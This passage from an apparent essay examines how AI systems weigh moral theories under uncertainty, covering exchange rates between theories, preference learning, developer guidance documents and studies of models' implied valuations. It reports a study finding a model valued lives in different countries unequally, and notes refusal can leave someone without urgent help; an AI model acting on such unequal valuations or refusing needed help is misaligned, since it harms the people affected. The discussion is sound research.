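Szabo and Modgil see the violation as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They blame aggregation methods that ignore context. In this example, though, the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 6 from every duty-based score changes none of that theory's verdicts, but the first option then wins by 3 to 2. A designer who lets the weights vary between options therefore has to justify each theory's zero point as well as its unit.

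Many chat models learn from people who compare pairs of answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) found that when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record, this training can act like the Borda rule, which scores each answer by how often it beats the alternatives. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 70 per cent, so the model learns to prefer B, though most raters prefer A to B. If the raters had never seen C, the model would have learned to prefer A. This method doesn't require a common unit for the raters' preferences, because a click doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. For the same reason, a rater who finds an answer appalling has no more influence than one who slightly dislikes it.

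### What developers tell their models

Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes how its Claude models should behave and relies more on good judgment than on clear rules. In it, the company asks Claude to avoid adopting a fixed ethical framework and to hold calibrated uncertainty across ethical positions, with the rigour and humility appropriate to factual claims. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, a commentary, quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in its "ethical practice". People can act well without resolving deep questions in moral philosophy, and Anthropic hopes that Claude can too.

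Calibration would give Claude sensible credences, but the truth-or-lie case shows that Claude would also need an exchange rate between the theories' scales. The comparison with factual claims fails here, because doubt about facts alone requires no such rate. A defender of the constitution could reply that a skilled person makes trade-offs without ever stating a rate. That may be right, but an unstated rate is harder for anyone else to check.

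The constitution also puts broad safety and the absolute prohibitions ahead of Claude's other ethical judgments, because Anthropic worries that its attempt to give Claude good values may fail. Like the gate on the length reward, this ordering protects what matters most without an exchange rate.

OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, describes its structure as a five-level "deontological chain of command". This chain determines whose instructions prevail when they conflict. If no instruction covers a moral question, the model needs another way to weigh the considerations.

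### Do models have stable exchange rates?

If nobody writes the rates down, researchers can try to infer them from a model's choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did this for outcomes such as saving a number of lives in a particular country. The researchers estimated the utility a model attaches to different quantities of each good and fitted a logarithmic curve, on which each further unit adds less. They then compared the curves to find how much of one good the model valued as much as a given amount of another. By this measure, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan.

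The published rates do not depend on the unit. If one good is worth three of another, the second is worth a third of the first, so the researchers can use goats or American lives as the common measure. But this is partly a result of the method, which combines comparisons in both directions. For example, the curves might imply that one X is worth two Ys, but also that one Y is worth a quarter of an X, which would make an X worth four Ys. The geometric mean of two and four is about 2.8, and working from Y to X gives exactly the inverse, so the combined rate is consistent even though the two comparisons disagree.

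Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the ranking of countries did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent. Forcing a choice can make a very weak leaning look like a definite value placed on human lives. They also gave five leading models of the time a survey of 180 questions and varied only the format, for instance by reversing the answer order. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the countries whose residents had answered the same questions.

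None of this directly tests whether a model's moral trade-offs change with the unit. An experimenter could tell a model to count a year of healthy human life as 1 and ask it to rank some grants under several moral theories, then repeat the exercise with a year of a hen's suffering as 1. There may be no published test of this kind.

*Mimicry without understanding* describes a 2026 experiment that someone could adapt. Models are told about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which are worth exactly the same although people tend to favour one of them. Each model then chooses between a fixed sum in the favoured currency and a lottery that pays either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas. The lottery is worth 10 either way, so a model that accepts a smaller fixed sum is giving up money to be sure of getting the favoured currency.

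The closest existing evidence may come from Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a customer to six models and asked for the customer's valuations in two ways. They asked for the highest price the customer would pay for a single item, and they also presented two priced offers and asked how far the price of one would have to change to make the customer indifferent between them. If a model says that a customer would pay $300 for one hotel room and $250 for another, and both rooms have the same listed price, it should also say that a $50 change in the price of one would make the customer indifferent.

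The two kinds of answers disagreed by large amounts for flights, apartments and hotels, and averaging over repeated calls did not remove the disagreement. No single set of dollar values could reproduce both kinds of answers. The models were guessing a customer's tastes, and a model might be more consistent about moral questions. But dollars gave the models a fixed and familiar unit, which moral theories lack. Anyone inferring a model's moral multiplier from its choices has to show first that the choices imply only one.

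### An AI with no pain of its own

An AI may have no pain of its own to use as a unit. In a comment on Shiller's essay, St. Jules suggested that such an AI could use a moral parliament or another method that needs no common unit.

In the comments on his post *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, he wrote that someone who has learned about suffering only from the outside could construct a single scale, but would have to make an arbitrary choice to do so. He thinks it is better to spread one's credence over several scales, possibly including those that humans and aliens would each use, and to resolve conflicts between them through bargaining.

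An AI with equal credence in human and chicken units could divide its money equally between Karnofsky's two grants, one for people and one for chickens. It would no longer have to choose one unit, but it would need a credence for each, and it is unclear what evidence could support those credences.

A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about human pain. Like the unfeeling robot that St. Jules's critic imagined, it can learn from this writing mostly how pains compare with one another. But an AI that acts for people may not need its own unit of measurement, because it can use theirs, just as an accountant can keep books in a currency she has never spent. This seems a good answer when the system's job is to apply its users' values to familiar choices.

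This approach works less well when the system has to decide how much other kinds of minds matter. Shiller would not simply extend the Moral Weights Project's method to non-biological systems. A commenter on St. Jules's post worried that using human units would lead planners to pursue artificial minds with an enormous capacity for feeling. If there is a one in a million chance that such a mind can feel ten million times as much as a person, it is worth ten people on average. St. Jules agreed that the method can lead to fanaticism if one maximises expected value, and said that people who find this unacceptable should give more weight to less fanatical moral views.

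### What a designer has to choose

A team building a system that handles moral uncertainty by averaging across theories has to choose a common unit, and can easily do so without noticing. For example, a prompt might ask a model to rate each option from 0 to 10 under every theory and average the scores. If the model gives each theory's best option 10 and its worst option 0, the team has adopted the range rule, and a white lie can count for as much as a murder. If the model instead saves extreme scores for extreme cases, the comparison between theories comes from the model. Ford and colleagues note that scores on a bounded scale need a stated interpretation. The team could, for instance, set the value of one point by naming a harm that counts equally under every theory, and then defend that claim.

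A system that bargains needs a fallback, and refusing to act isn't a neutral one on every theory. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and the system picks the response with the highest product of gains over refusing. One response is worth 10 on the first theory and 2 on the second, another is worth 6 and 5, and refusing is worth 0 on both. The second response has the higher product, 30 to 20. If refusing is instead worth −10 on the second theory, because it leaves someone without urgent help, the products become 10 × 12 = 120 and 6 × 15 = 90. The first response now wins, so the second theory has lost influence because it counts refusal as more harmful.

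The set of options matters more for an AI than for most human planners, because an AI agent often generates its own. If a rule rescales theories within each decision, the agent could change the result by thinking of one more terrible option, just as answer C changed the result in the training example. The team can have the agent discard such options first, as Abdullah could ignore the migraine research. That would remove C, but A and B would then tie, because the rule would still ignore B's larger advantage in safety. A scale fixed in advance solves both problems, provided the team can say what it should be.

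Designers must also decide whether the scale can change later, because a scale that nobody can revise would preserve their mistakes. In an essay on handing decisions over to AI systems, Forethought argues that these systems should consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result, because the alternative may be to lock in current values. Anthropic's constitution likewise treats moral knowledge as still evolving.

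Revising the multiplier is also risky. If it shifts towards whichever theory the latest paper supports, the system can end up taking the bold option every time in Gustafsson's example, a plan that is worse on every theory. The team could reduce this risk by storing the multiplier separately from the credences, so that new evidence for a theory doesn't automatically change its unit. People could then review the argument for any new multiplier before the system uses it, and check how it would affect plans already under way.
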